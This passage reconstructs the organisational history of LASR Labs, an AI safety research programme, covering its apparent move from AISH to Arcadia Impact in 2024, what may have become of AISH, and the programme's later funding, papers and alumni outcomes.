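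Three months later Robertson was the contact for applicants to LASR Labs. Coefficient Giving's *Erin Robertson* describes Robertson as Arcadia's founder and co-director, who ran LASR Labs there. Hardie, the other co-director, has called LASR Labs one of Arcadia's main programmes. So Arcadia probably took over LASR Labs between January and April 2024, although nobody seems to have announced a transfer. Arcadia was then a community interest company, a British form of business for social purposes. Its charity dates from 27 February 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *ARCADIA IMPACT*.

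It is less clear what happened to AISH itself. In November 2023 it was advertising for supervisors and organisers for "the Labs 2024 programme", which suggests that it expected the Labs to continue but lacked people to run them. In the April announcement, "previously run as" refers only to the programme. Griffin co-wrote both that announcement and the October one, so at least one person seems to have moved from AISH to LASR Labs.

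AISH most likely handed over its one substantial programme and then wound down, with or without formally closing. A simple change of name is unlikely, because the programme ended up with different managers, in an organisation that had existed for as long as AISH. A formal merger is possible, but there is no public notice of one, and Arcadia's company has never had any directors besides Hardie and Robertson.

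LASR Labs has continued to increase its support for participants and to become more academic. It took applications until 20 September 2026 for a round that runs from 11 January to 9 April 2027, pays £15,000 and covers food and flights. Its teams had three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025. It reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, again without a comparison group. Robertson left for Coefficient Giving in May 2026. In Oxford, the now independent student group, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), supports technical and governance work and still aims to introduce students to the field.
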